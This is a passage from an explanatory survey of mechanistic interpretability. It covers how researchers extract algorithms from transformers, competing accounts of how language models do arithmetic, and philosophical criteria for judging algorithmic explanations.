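The failed extraction for the language with 0s, 1s and 2s agrees with theory, which predicts that C-RASP cannot express it. But to recognize this language, an ordinary program needs only to remember the most recent symbol other than 2. Similarly, a program can determine whether the number of 1s is even by switching between "even" and "odd" at each 1. Whether an algorithm is short depends on the operations available, so the lack of a short RASP program does not rule out a short program in another language.

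All the failures in the main results happened at the same step, when no version of the model with linear layer normalization matched the original on 90% of inputs. The experiment therefore directly tests whether that simplification works, and only indirectly tests whether the network has a short program. Huang and colleagues also pruned the failed models with their original layer normalization, and most still needed many of their connections. This makes it more likely that these models really are complicated, though it does not explain the failure at depth 3.

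Another problem is that a program must reproduce the model's answers, including its mistakes, on inputs of up to 150 tokens. If a network follows a simple procedure up to 50 tokens and then breaks down, that procedure will not count as a match. Huang and colleagues examined six models that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens but did badly on inputs of more than 100. When they required a match only up to 50 tokens, they could decompile three of the six. For those three, the original failure did not mean that the model lacked a simple procedure for the inputs it could handle. They still could not decompile the other three, which may have had no such procedure even for short inputs.

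Training snapshots also support this conclusion. After 1,400 steps, one network correctly copied over 99% of lists of length up to 100 and 81% of lists of length 101 to 150. The method could not decompile the network at that step, but did so once training had finished. The lookup may well have been in place at step 1,400, with some other activity still mixed in.

A successful extraction is good evidence for an algorithm, but a failed one is much weaker evidence against it. The successful extractions also come from small models, each trained on a single task. Huang and colleagues doubt that an entire language model has a short RASP program, because its training data are so varied. They think it may contain short programs for particular tasks, and the induction heads in real language models are a reason to look for them.

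### Starting with the algorithm

Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) avoid searching for a program by building the algorithm into a network before training. Their paper, *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, distinguishes two kinds of algorithmic account. Generic accounts, such as the dozen-line loop for a transformer, fit every network with a certain architecture, whatever its weights. Specific accounts, such as the extracted programs for copying and counting letters, describe the algorithm that a particular network's learned weights carry out.

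The paper's case study is texture classification. Zhang and colleagues assume that each texture comes from a random process with characteristic statistics, and that a single image is enough to estimate those statistics. The algorithm filters the image for detail at various scales and in various directions, takes the size of the responses, repeats this for some combinations of filters, and averages the results over the image. The researchers set a network's initial weights so that it carries out exactly these steps.

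Real images don't fit the assumptions perfectly, so the network still needs some training. Ordinary training could move the weights so far that they no longer clearly relate to the algorithm, a problem that Zhang and colleagues call the algorithmic alignment gap. To prevent this, they limit the distance between the trained weights and the initial ones. Under a stability condition, they also prove a bound on how much worse the network can do on new images than on its training images. The bound grows in proportion to the permitted distance and shrinks with the square root of the number of training images.

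Zhang and colleagues claim only that the trained network roughly keeps its original interpretation. Distance between weights is an indirect measure of whether it does. A small change can matter a great deal if an intermediate result is close to a threshold. Large changes may not affect the algorithm, as with the rescaled weights in the two-unit network that returned the larger of two numbers. Interchange interventions on the trained network would test more directly whether the original steps remain.

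## Language models doing arithmetic: when no single algorithm fits

A language model learns to add as a by-product of predicting text, with the same weights it uses for grammar and geography. Huang and colleagues thought that such a model might still contain short programs for particular tasks. Addition is a good place to look for one because people know several short ways to do it.

Three research teams have studied how language models do arithmetic, and their findings seem to conflict. One found thousands of narrow rules, another found a version of the Clock algorithm, and a third found two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the answer and one that computes its last digit.

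### Thousands of narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts were bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300 and the four basic operations. These models treat each of these numbers as one token, so they must produce the whole answer in a single forward pass.

To find which components matter, the researchers used interchange interventions between two problems, one component at a time, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. In Llama3-8B, six attention heads were enough for addition. The most important heads each copy one number or the operator to the last position, where the units of the later layers do most of the computation. About 200 units in each of those layers (1.5%) are enough to get the right answer.

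Many of these units follow a simple rule. One is active in subtraction when the answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the answer has a 5 in the tens place, when one of the numbers leaves remainder 2 after division by 5, or when the two numbers are equal. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics". As pseudocode, it is:

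```
for each rule:
    if a and b meet the rule's condition, raise the scores of its answers
return the answer with the highest score
```

Several rules can identify the answer together even if none of them does so alone. For 226 − 68, suppose one rule supports the numbers from 150 to 180, another supports numbers that end in 8, and a third supports numbers that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. The first two rules both support 158, 168 and 178, and of these the third supports only 158.

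The study reports that its circuit accounts for 96% of Llama3-8B's performance, measured by the score of the right answer when everything outside the circuit is set to its average activity. But the circuit consists of attention heads and whole layers, so this figure does not test the rules proposed for individual units.

The researchers defined a few families of rules, including ranges, remainders and digit patterns. They labelled a unit with a rule if the problems that most activated it overlapped by at least 60% with the problems the rule covers. This labelled 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation. When they switched off all the units with a given label, accuracy on the problems that rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. It usually fell less on other problems. Accuracy did not fall further partly because the remaining rules still supported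 the right answer.

In another test, researchers switched off units whose rules applied to a particular problem. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of units with unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant units per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

So the labels predict which problems a unit matters for. But the study did not replace the units with their written rules and check whether the model could still calculate, as Nanda and colleagues did with their formulas for the Clock. With an overlap of 60%, a label can also be wrong about many individual problems.

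### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. They first examined how the models represent numbers. A Fourier transform of GPT-J's vectors for numbers showed waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The vectors also had a component that increased almost linearly with the number. They added a wave that repeats every 100 numbers to their description of these vectors, partly because people write numbers in base ten.

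Each wave places the numbers around a circle, and the straight line gives them a height, so together they form a kind of helix. Nine values specify a number's position on it: two coordinates for each of the four circles, plus the height.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced its vector for that number with one calculated for the right number and measured how much the score of the right answer rose.

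| Replacement vector | Rise in score at the best layer |
|---|---|
| The model's own vector for the right number | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the height | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which the vectors vary most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. Removing the helix from the vectors did about as much damage as removing the vectors. But on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the helix did worse than the nine general directions, so the vectors probably contain other structure too.

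Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with a version of the Clock. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the last position, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Units in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for *a* + *b*, which units in layers 19 to 27 convert into scores for the possible answers. For 36 + 59, the circle of 10 gives a last digit of 5, the circle of 100 gives 95, and the height separates 95 from 195.

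There is good evidence that GPT-J represents the answer as a helix. At some layers, the helix described the activity at the last position better than 27 general directions did. The account of single units is rougher. About 1% of GPT-J's units were enough for the model to answer 80% of the prompts. When the researchers replaced the inputs of these units with wave formulas, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

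Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the units do the addition itself with the trigonometric formulas for the sum of two angles, but they could not find this calculation in the model. Finding the answer on a circle does not show that the model uses the Clock, because the Pizza also produces an answer on a circle. The evidence for the Clock is also weaker in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models at 98.0%, and the researchers think this model probably uses a modified algorithm.

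### Two paths through 36 + 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a substitute for the model's ordinary units, made of 30 million features that are easier to label, and traced which features influenced which on a given prompt. For 36 + 59, the main paths amount to this:

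```
rough = stored result for "near 36" plus "near 60"          (about 92)
last  = stored result for "ends in 6" plus "ends in 9"      (5)
return the number closest to rough that ends in last
```

Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to the estimate of 92. The estimate has to be within 5 of the right answer, since an estimate of 89 would give 85. The estimate already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9, so no step in this procedure carries a 1.

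A single unit cannot recognize a sum on its own. Suppose a unit's total is one contribution from *a* plus one from *b*. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 then add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If it is active for both sums that equal 5, it must also be active for at least one of the others. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, which is provided by features that store results for pairs of digits, such as "ends in 6 and ends in 9".

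Anthropic's researchers tested the paths by suppressing features. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the answer changed from 95 to 98. Only the last digit changed, which is consistent with two separate paths. Suppressing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, which the pseudocode does not explain.

The feature for 6 + 9 is also active outside ordinary sums, such as when the model has to predict the publication year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. The model therefore reuses the stored result across different kinds of prompt, much like a subroutine.

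The pseudocode simplifies a diagram that was already simplified. Lindsey and colleagues grouped the features by hand, and the substitute model does not reproduce the original exactly. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### How the model described its method

When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. But when they traced the answer in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before.

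According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations people write, but its method of adding comes from whatever training did to the weights. The explanation is partly right, because the model does combine 6 and 9 to get the last digit. But it also includes a carry and a separate sum of the tens, and neither appears in the traced paths.

A model's description of its own method is therefore a hypothesis about the network, and researchers have to test it like any other. One exchange cannot show how often such descriptions are wrong. But if a model writes out its working before it answers, the digits it writes become input for the later steps, so it may really carry the 1.

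### One unit under several descriptions

Much of the apparent disagreement is about the level of detail. Suppose that a unit's input is a wave in a + b that repeats every 10 numbers and peaks at 1 when the sum ends in 5. The input is 0.81 when the sum ends in 4 or 6, so if the unit needs more than 0.9 to become active, it responds only to sums that end in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe this unit by its wave, and Nikankin and colleagues by the rule it follows. A wave that repeats every 100 numbers would instead give a rule about a range of sums.

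The two accounts can also describe different stages of the computation. A unit can respond to "the sum ends in 5" only if the model has already combined the last digits. The helix account is an attempt to explain how the model combines them, which the rule leaves unexplained.

Some differences remain between the Clock and a set of separate rules. Llama3-8B has a unit for subtraction answers that are divisible by 8, but the helix has no circle with period 8. The Clock also requires the model to form a single variable, *a + b*, before it scores the answers, while separate rules don't need this variable because each can respond to *a* and *b* in its own way. The answer's helix is good evidence that GPT-J forms the variable, but weaker evidence that Llama3.1-8B does.

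Later work has not settled the question. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) compared possible shapes for the representations of quantities in arithmetic problems in GPT-J, Llama and Pythia models. A ribbon had the most support in 24 of 33 combinations of quantity and model, and a torus in 8. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), which swaps numbers and operators between runs, concludes that there is still no unified account of arithmetic in language models.

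### Between an algorithm and a lookup table

A table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 300 would have 90,601 entries. Llama3-8B computes these sums with about 3,200 important units in its later layers, and many of their rules cover hundreds or thousands of sums, so the model has not simply stored the table.

The pseudocode for the rules is only a few lines long, but it does not count as a short algorithm, because everything specific is in the list of rules it reads in. The general loop that fits every transformer also gets everything specific from what it reads in.

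A long list of rules can have a short description if a short principle generates it. In the template that McCracken and colleagues proposed for modular addition, many units also raise the scores of sets of answers, but the template specifies how to choose those sets and why the right answer scores highest. For Llama3-8B, researchers have families of rules, but no principle that determines which ranges and remainders are needed. Until someone finds one, "compressed table" seems the best name for this account.

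### What the errors reveal

The accounts predict different mistakes. If a model used the school method but sometimes failed to carry, its wrong answers would be 10 too small and would occur only when the last digits add up to 10 or more. If it combined a last digit with a poor estimate of the sum's size, its wrong answers would be 10 too large or 10 too small, whether or not the sum needed a carry.

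The Clock also predicts errors of 10. With equal weights on the four circles, the right answer scores 4. An answer that is off by 10 matches it on the circles of 2, 5 and 10 and is a tenth of a turn away on the circle of 100, so it scores 3.81. An answer that is off by 1 scores 1.12.

When GPT-J gave a wrong number, its answer was 10 too small in 45.7% of cases and 10 too large in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether the answers that were 10 too small came mainly from sums that need a carry, and found no significant link. This is evidence against GPT-J using the school method, but it does not distinguish the Clock from a combination of rough size and last digit, because both predict the same mistakes.

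Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more applicable rules on average, but those rules gave slightly less total support to the right answer. This is weak evidence for the rules, because any account in which the highest-scoring answer wins predicts less support for the right answer when the model fails. A stronger test would use the rules to predict which problems the model will get wrong and what it will answer instead.

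### Longer numbers

The school method works for numbers of any length, but combining a rough size with a last digit works only for short ones, because the estimate must always be within 5 of the true sum. This is feasible for a sum near 100. For ten-digit numbers it would require an accuracy of about one part in a billion, so a model that adds such numbers has to work in pieces.

The direction in GPT-J's helix that grows steadily from 0 to 99 jumps at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. GPT-J answered 80.5% of sums correctly with numbers up to 99. In the study by Nikankin and colleagues, it answered only 23% correctly with numbers up to 300, although the prompts also differed.

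Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, tested much longer numbers on Qwen3-4B, a newer model that reads and writes numbers one digit at a time. They gave it 10,000 problems, each with three ten-digit numbers to add. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it needs each carry before it has written the columns the carry comes from. The researchers propose that it estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds down:

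```
for each column, from the left:
    r        = sum of the digits in this column
    pressure = (next column's sum)/10 + (the one after)/100 + ...
    carry    = whole part of (pressure + noise)
    write the last digit of r + carry
```

In 123 + 392 + 136, *r* is 5 for the hundreds column. The tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11, so the pressure is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. This rounds down to a carry of 1, so the model outputs 5 + 1 = 6, the first digit of 651.

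The noise explains the errors. Wen and colleagues estimated from Qwen3-4B's mistakes that the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.05. At a pressure of 1.51, noise of this size is unlikely to change the digit, because 1.51 is far from a whole number. At 1.98, noise would push the pressure past 2 about a third of the time, making the digit 1 too high. The measured error rates rose sharply near whole numbers, and the predicted curve explained 80% of the variation in off-by-one errors. Unlike the list of rules, this short procedure predicts which digits are likely to be wrong.

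The evidence that the model carries out these steps is less complete. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the column sum and the carry from the last layer, with accuracies of 98.6% and 96.8%. Using the decoded column sum and pressure to correct inconsistent digits raised the proportion of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. In a related test, Wen and colleagues supplied the true value of either the carry or the column sum and decoded the other. The decoded carry was less reliable, since 96.0% of digits were correct with the true carry but only 90.5% with the true column sum.

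Wen and colleagues also pushed the last layer's activity from one digit towards the next, and the model's answer changed with a smaller push in borderline cases than in clear ones. But the model has nearly chosen its digit by the last layer, and many other procedures would therefore give the same result. They acknowledge that they have not located the circuit that does the addition. A collection of overlapping rules about size could also produce a blurred estimate of the carry. In that case, the short procedure would be a good approximation to a model that uses thousands of rules.

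### Which findings carry over to newer models

How a model splits numbers into tokens probably matters a great deal. GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3 read a number such as 226 as one token, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that models with single-digit tokens might give different results. Qwen3-4B seems to support this, since it appears to depend on something like a carry. By contrast, Sutter and colleagues found that removing the supposed carry variable from Llama 3.1 8B hardly affected two-digit addition.

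Models from several developers contain separate information about size and last digits, so this finding is the most likely to recur in other models. The Clock is less likely to recur, because the evidence for it is weaker in Llama3.1-8B than in GPT-J. Results from a model with 4 billion weights may not hold for the largest current models, whose weights outside researchers usually cannot inspect.

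All these studies examined models that answer directly. Many newer models write out their working at length first, or pass the calculation to a program. The studies may still describe how such a model adds 6 and 9 within one step, but the procedure for a long sum would be partly in the text it writes or the program it runs.

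## What makes an algorithmic explanation satisfying

Researchers judge explanations by several standards, because a poor explanation can do well on any one of them. They ask whether an explanation matches the model, how short it is, how much it leaves unexplained, whether it predicts what the model does on new inputs, and whether it helps people change the model. For example, a few lines of pseudocode for how a language model adds can be easy to follow but wrong about the model, and an accurate description of thousands of its units can still leave a reader with little understanding of the method.

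Agreed standards would help settle real disputes. For example, researchers have given two explanations of networks that combine permutations, one using matrices and the other using cosets. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, note that both explanations seemed valid although their mechanisms were incompatible. They argue that without criteria, researchers can only suspend judgement or follow their own taste.

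### Which explanations count as mechanistic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field as the study of explanations that meet four conditions:

- Model-level: the explanation is about the network itself, not about the larger system that picks a token, calls tools or combines several models.
- Ontic: the explanation refers only to things that really exist in the network. "The ether pushed a bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes, but there is no ether.
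- Causal-mechanistic: the explanation gives a chain of causes from input to output, with no gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but gives no such chain.
- Falsifiable: the explanation makes predictions that a test could show to be wrong.

The third condition excludes explanations that only give a purpose, such as "the heart is for pumping blood". Marr's explanation of why a cash register adds also gives only a purpose, so by this definition the "why" of his computational level is not a mechanistic explanation by itself.

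A complete record of every calculation in a forward pass meets all four conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this record the "straightforward explanation" and agree that it is valid but not good. Their definition therefore sets a minimum, and other standards are needed to judge whether an explanation is good.

### Matching the steps as well as the answers

An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the explanation's intermediate values to match the model's activations at each stage. Merge sort is a behaviourally faithful explanation of a machine that runs selection sort, but not an explanatorily faithful one.

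They argue that this goal makes sense because a network that generalizes already contains an implicit explanation of its behaviour in the computations it has learned. This seems to assume that there is a single explanation to find. If two algorithms both match the network's activations under different alignment maps, the explanation inside the network is not yet well defined.

Researchers also test circuits for completeness and minimality, in addition to faithfulness. A proposed circuit is complete if removing any set of its parts from both the circuit and the whole model leaves the two performing about equally well. It is minimal if, for each part, there is some set of other parts such that, once they are removed, removing that part too noticeably changes the circuit's performance.

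The small XOR network, in which h3 is a spare copy of h1, shows why the tests are useful. The circuit of h1 and h2 gets all four inputs right, so it is behaviourally faithful. But if we remove h1, the circuit gets only three right, while the whole network still gets four because h3 replaces it, so the circuit is incomplete. Adding h3 makes the circuit complete, and it is still minimal because h1 matters once h3 is removed.

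Checking every set of parts quickly becomes impossible as networks get larger. The three tests can also conflict, and search algorithms usually find circuits that only roughly satisfy them.

### Short explanations and what they leave out

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of things an explanation mentions, conciseness is the number of bits needed to write it down, and Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently. Parsimony is the easiest to cheat, because a very complicated thing, such as the Pizza algorithm's doubling step, adds only one to the count, the same as a very simple thing.

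The choice of measure has practical effects. Sparse autoencoders are usually trained to have few active features, a form of parsimony. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, minimizing description length instead gave researchers a principled way to choose the total number of features and avoided unwanted splitting of one feature into several.

Description length also depends on what the reader already knows. "Take the Fourier transform" is a short instruction for a physicist but a long one for anyone who first needs the definition. A shorter description also may not be easier to understand, just as compressing a file doesn't make its contents clearer.

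Every short account omits something, so we also need to know what it omits. Researchers usually report the percentage of a model's performance, or of the variation in its scores, that an explanation recovers. This figure can mislead because a wrong formula may also score highly, as the Clock formula did on a network with fixed attention. It also weights all cases equally, so an explanation that reproduces 99.9% of a model's answers could miss every instance of a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand answers. A more informative test is to delete what the explanation omits, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition, and see whether the network still works.

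How much an explanation can leave unexplained depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob as saying that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". A rough account may be enough to steer a model, but guaranteeing its behaviour requires a much finer one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that people must also choose how to measure precision, and that this choice depends on their aims too.

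### Compact proofs

In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proposed a way to score an explanation's faithfulness and brevity together. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe it, researchers turn the explanation into a program that takes the model's weights and returns a proven lower bound on the model's accuracy. They then score the explanation on how close this bound is to the true accuracy and how much computation the proof needs.

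A small example shows how an explanation can shorten a proof. Take the two-unit network that returns the larger of two numbers, and suppose that training left its last two weights slightly off:

```
h1 = how far a exceeds b, or 0 if it does not
h2 = b
y  = 1.005*h1 + 0.995*h2
```

The inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 99, and we round *y* to get the answer. Here are three ways to prove something about the network's accuracy:

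| Proof | Work | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every pair of inputs | 10,000 runs | 100% |
| Limit the error from each unit separately | A few steps | 0% |
| Use the fact that *b* plus the excess is the larger number | A few steps | 100% |

In the second proof, each unit's value is at most 99, so each contributes an error of at most 0.495. Their combined error could reach 0.99, so rounding might give the wrong answer. The third proof uses the algorithm. If *a* is larger, h1 and h2 add up to *a*, so their combined error is at most 0.005 × *a*, which is no more than 0.495. If *a* is not larger, only h2 contributes, and its error is also at most 0.495, so rounding always gives the right answer.

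In real networks, a shorter proof usually gives a weaker guarantee. A better explanation allows a tighter guarantee for the same amount of computation. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations led to tighter guarantees and shorter proofs. Guarantees can still be loose, though. The error limits that Yip and colleagues proved for the Pizza's doubling step were at least ten times the actual errors.

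Compact proofs make gaps in an explanation hard to hide, because a vague step can't be used in a proof. But somebody has to find the explanation by other means first, and nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models. A guarantee about accuracy also covers only how often a model is right, so it doesn't have to explain the model's mistakes, which may be what people most want to understand.

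### New inputs and interventions

Testing an explanation on new inputs helps show whether it does more than summarize the old ones. The test is stronger when the new inputs differ more from the old. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's scheme, an explanation can earn the highest mark only if it is tested on examples chosen to make it fail.

Indirect-object identification shows how easier tests can mislead. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reports that the circuit for completing sentences about John, Mary and a drink breaks down after small changes in syntax. Its components do reappear in other tasks. The circuit may therefore be a good explanation of how a model completes one sentence pattern, but a poor one of how it identifies indirect objects.

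Another test is whether an explanation is useful in practice. For example, researchers have tried to use sparse autoencoder features to remove knowledge from models and to build more robust classifiers. Success suggests that an explanation describes something real, but being able to control a model's output is weak evidence on its own. Sutter and colleagues could change Llama's sums by manipulating a supposed carry variable, even though the model hardly needed it.

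*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) discusses a study of how a GPT model recalls facts. Finding the layers that carry a fact did not mean that researchers could edit the fact by changing those layers. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the researchers knew where the information was but misjudged what the layers did with it, because nobody had worked out the whole sequence of steps.

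### A list of explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine these standards in a longer list of "explanatory virtues", properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true. They draw on four approaches in the philosophy of science: Bayesian reasoning about probabilities, Thomas Kuhn's criteria for choosing between theories, the work of Karl Popper and David Deutsch on testing theories, and Carl Hempel's view that explanations appeal to general laws. The main virtues are:

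| Virtue | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The explanation makes the observed data probable |
| Precision | It commits itself to definite predictions |
| Prior probability | It fits what people already know |
| Co-explanation | It accounts for observations together, beyond accounting for each separately |
| Unification | It would be expected to connect many different observations |
| Consistency | It contains no contradictions |
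| Simplicity | It is short or uses few elements |
| Fruitfulness | It makes new data probable |
| Falsifiability | It makes predictions that could fail |
| Being hard to vary | Small changes to it make it worse |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles |

Most of these have a formula. Co-explanation, for instance, is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of all the data together divided by the product of the probabilities of each observation. Suppose two attention heads are each active on half of all inputs, and always on the same ones. In an account that treats the heads as independent, the probability that both are active is ½ × ½ = ¼. In an account where both heads copy one signal, it is ½. Both accounts predict each head equally well, but the second has log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit more co-explanation for each input on which both heads are active.

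An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would increase its log accuracy minus its complexity. This criterion is meant to rule out theories that people can rescue from any failed prediction by adding another special case.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the most important virtues for choosing between valid explanations are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. The complete record of a single forward pass does badly on all three. But the weights themselves predict every new output exactly, so they would be perfectly fruitful by the formula, and the main objection to them would be their length.

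They also judge four methods:

- Clustering groups similar inputs or activations and treats a typical member as a guide to the rest. The result is testable and can be as simple as one likes, but it gives no chain of causes.
- Sparse autoencoders do well on accuracy and reasonably on simplicity. They are easy to vary, though, because some features have little effect on what the model does, and researchers can keep adding more.
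- Circuits give causes and can fail tests. However, researchers usually study them one at a time, and few principles predict which circuits a network will contain.
- Compact proofs do best, since they reward accuracy and simplicity directly and usually need a causal explanation to guarantee anything.

The comparison is a little uneven, because compact proofs evaluate explanations that other methods produce. The marks are also less objective than the formulas make them seem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assigned them using a written rubric, and they acknowledge that the right measure of simplicity for this field is an open question. Simplicity is evidence that an explanation is true only if networks tend to have simple descriptions, and Lillicrap and Kording doubt that they do for complex tasks.

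The complaint about missing principles seems justified. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact. The rule relating the number of frequencies to the modulus in modular addition is closer to what they want, because it applies to networks nobody has examined.

### Whether every part must correspond to something real

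Philosophers disagree about how closely the parts of an explanation must match the parts of a system. In 2011, David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed a strict requirement, which Zednik quotes in *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*. They held that the variables in a successful model must correspond to components, activities, properties or organizational features of the mechanism, and that the dependencies between those variables must correspond to causal relations in the mechanism.

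Under this rule, an explanation must be correct, but it can be a "mechanism sketch" that omits details for later research to fill in. The three-step algorithm for comparing pairs satisfies the rule for the hand-built network, although it leaves out four of the hidden units. It does not satisfy the rule for the recoded circuit, because no part of that circuit holds B2.

Daniel Weiskopf objects that good models often contain things that could not exist. His example is John Hummel and Irving Biederman's 1992 model of object recognition, which includes links that carry signals at infinite speed. Weiskopf argues that the modellers did not clearly intend to replace these links with anything better, because the links let them see what synchronized firing contributes by itself. On this view, describing a system's functions and how they fit together can explain its behaviour without describing its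 physical parts.

Zednik replies that making one factor easier to understand is not the same as explaining the behaviour. A model with infinitely fast links may reproduce broad trends but probably not exact reaction times. He expects researchers to replace such unrealistic assumptions with realistic ones as people ask for more detail.

The account of the Pizza algorithm's doubling step is a useful test because its exact formula assumes infinitely many units. The formula shows why doubling works in any network with enough evenly spread units, so Weiskopf's point seems right about the general question. Zednik's seems right about a particular network, whose small errors depend on its actual units. The idealization is much easier to accept here because researchers could measure how far it was from the truth.

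A more radical objection is that an algorithm may add nothing to the explanation if the physical parts do all the causing. Zednik answers that the algorithm describes what operations take place and the implementation describes where, so neither description repeats the other. He also denies that research on operations can proceed independently of research on the parts, since finding the parts has often helped scientists identify what those parts do. Nanda and colleagues found the Clock this way, starting from the frequencies in a table of weights.

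According to James Woodward, an explanation should identify what makes a difference to an outcome and answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Geiger and colleagues adopt this approach and point out that, by this standard alone, the three-step account of the recoded circuit looks faultless. It correctly answers every such question that the algorithm raises.

They think the account still seems unsatisfying because people rarely want to explain one fixed behaviour of one system at one time. People want to know how the system will behave on untried inputs, after more training, and on tasks that nobody has fully defined. Geiger and colleagues cite Angela Potochnik, among others, for the view that a good explanation suits the goals, interests and limitations of the people who use it. That view allows a description to be false in some details if it helps those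 people with what they need.

### A simple algorithm with exceptions

Choosing a description is hardest when a network follows a simple algorithm except on a few inputs. For example, one network runs the three-step algorithm but treats one pair of different objects as a match. We can describe it by the simple algorithm, or by an exact one that includes the exception. If there are 100 possible objects, the exception is one of 10,000 possible second pairs.

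Under the formula for being hard to vary, which description is better depends on the evidence. Suppose the simple description allows for one error in 10,000. It then loses log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, each time the odd pair appears in a test. The exact description loses nothing in the tests, but it needs 13.3 bits to identify the pair, plus a few for the wording. If the pair appears once in 10,000 tests, the two descriptions score nearly the same. If it appears ten times in 100,000 tests, the simple description has lost about 147 bits in total, and the exact one is clearly better.

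Geiger and colleagues give two reasons why the simple description might still explain more. If the larger system tends to correct the wrong answer, the simple algorithm describes what the network is moving towards. Simpler algorithms may also be better guides to new kinds of object, since we would learn nothing about those from one odd pair.

The simple algorithm is better for predicting how the network will generalize, and the exact one is better for deciding whether to trust the network with inputs it already handles. The most useful explanation would state the simple algorithm and list the known exceptions separately. This stops working if the list keeps growing, because the list then contains most of the information.

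Griffiths and colleagues suggest another way to keep the simple account, by moving it to a different level. Writing mainly about the human mind, they argue that rules of logic or grammar can correctly describe the problem a system solves, while a neural network solves it only approximately and by other means. Psychologists have long taken people's ability to combine ideas in new ways as evidence that the mind manipulates symbols by rules, but neural networks now show similar abilities without such rules built in. People also depart from the rules when, like language models, they let their knowledge of the world interfere with judging whether an argument is logically valid.

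Griffiths and colleagues add that the choice of formalism does not determine the level of an explanation. Bayes' rule, for example, can describe either the best possible conclusion from some evidence or the steps a person takes to reach a conclusion. Pseudocode has the same ambiguity.

For the network with one odd pair, the three-step algorithm might therefore describe only the task, and the mistake would be an error of approximation. But the algorithm might also describe the steps inside the network, since interventions on the trained pairs network supported the algorithm's intermediate steps. Griffiths and colleagues allow that networks may implement symbolic systems to some degree, and call for more research on the networks' mechanisms to find out.

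### Doubts about full reverse engineering

Some critics question whether fully explaining a network's mechanisms is a sensible goal. Vilas and colleagues summarize their objections. Researchers do not understand their own methods well enough, so the results may create a false sense of understanding. Findings from small problems may not carry over to the large models people care about. The field also lacks a shared idea of what it means to understand a model, which tempts researchers to study whatever their tools can measure. Other work suggests that finding explanations in terms of the smallest parts may take too much computation in large models.

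Neuroscience offers a discouraging precedent. Neuroscientists who set out to map all the brain's connections expected the map to lead to explanations of mental abilities. Vilas and colleagues cite the verdict that these projects "overpromised and underdelivered". They say this happened because circuits rarely correspond one to one with functions, and because there are too many possible patterns to search without assumptions about what to look for. The experiment on the 6502 chip ran into similar problems.

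They reply that researchers should combine levels instead of giving up. Researchers can use a hypothesis about the steps of a task to decide what to look for, and their findings narrow down which steps are plausible. For example, neuroscientists had long known which brain areas help process speech, but they understood what each area does much better after they proposed a sequence of computational steps.

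The advice is sound but should not become a rule, because researchers discovered the Clock by starting from the parts. That approach worked because the network was small and a Fourier transform happened to reveal the right variables.

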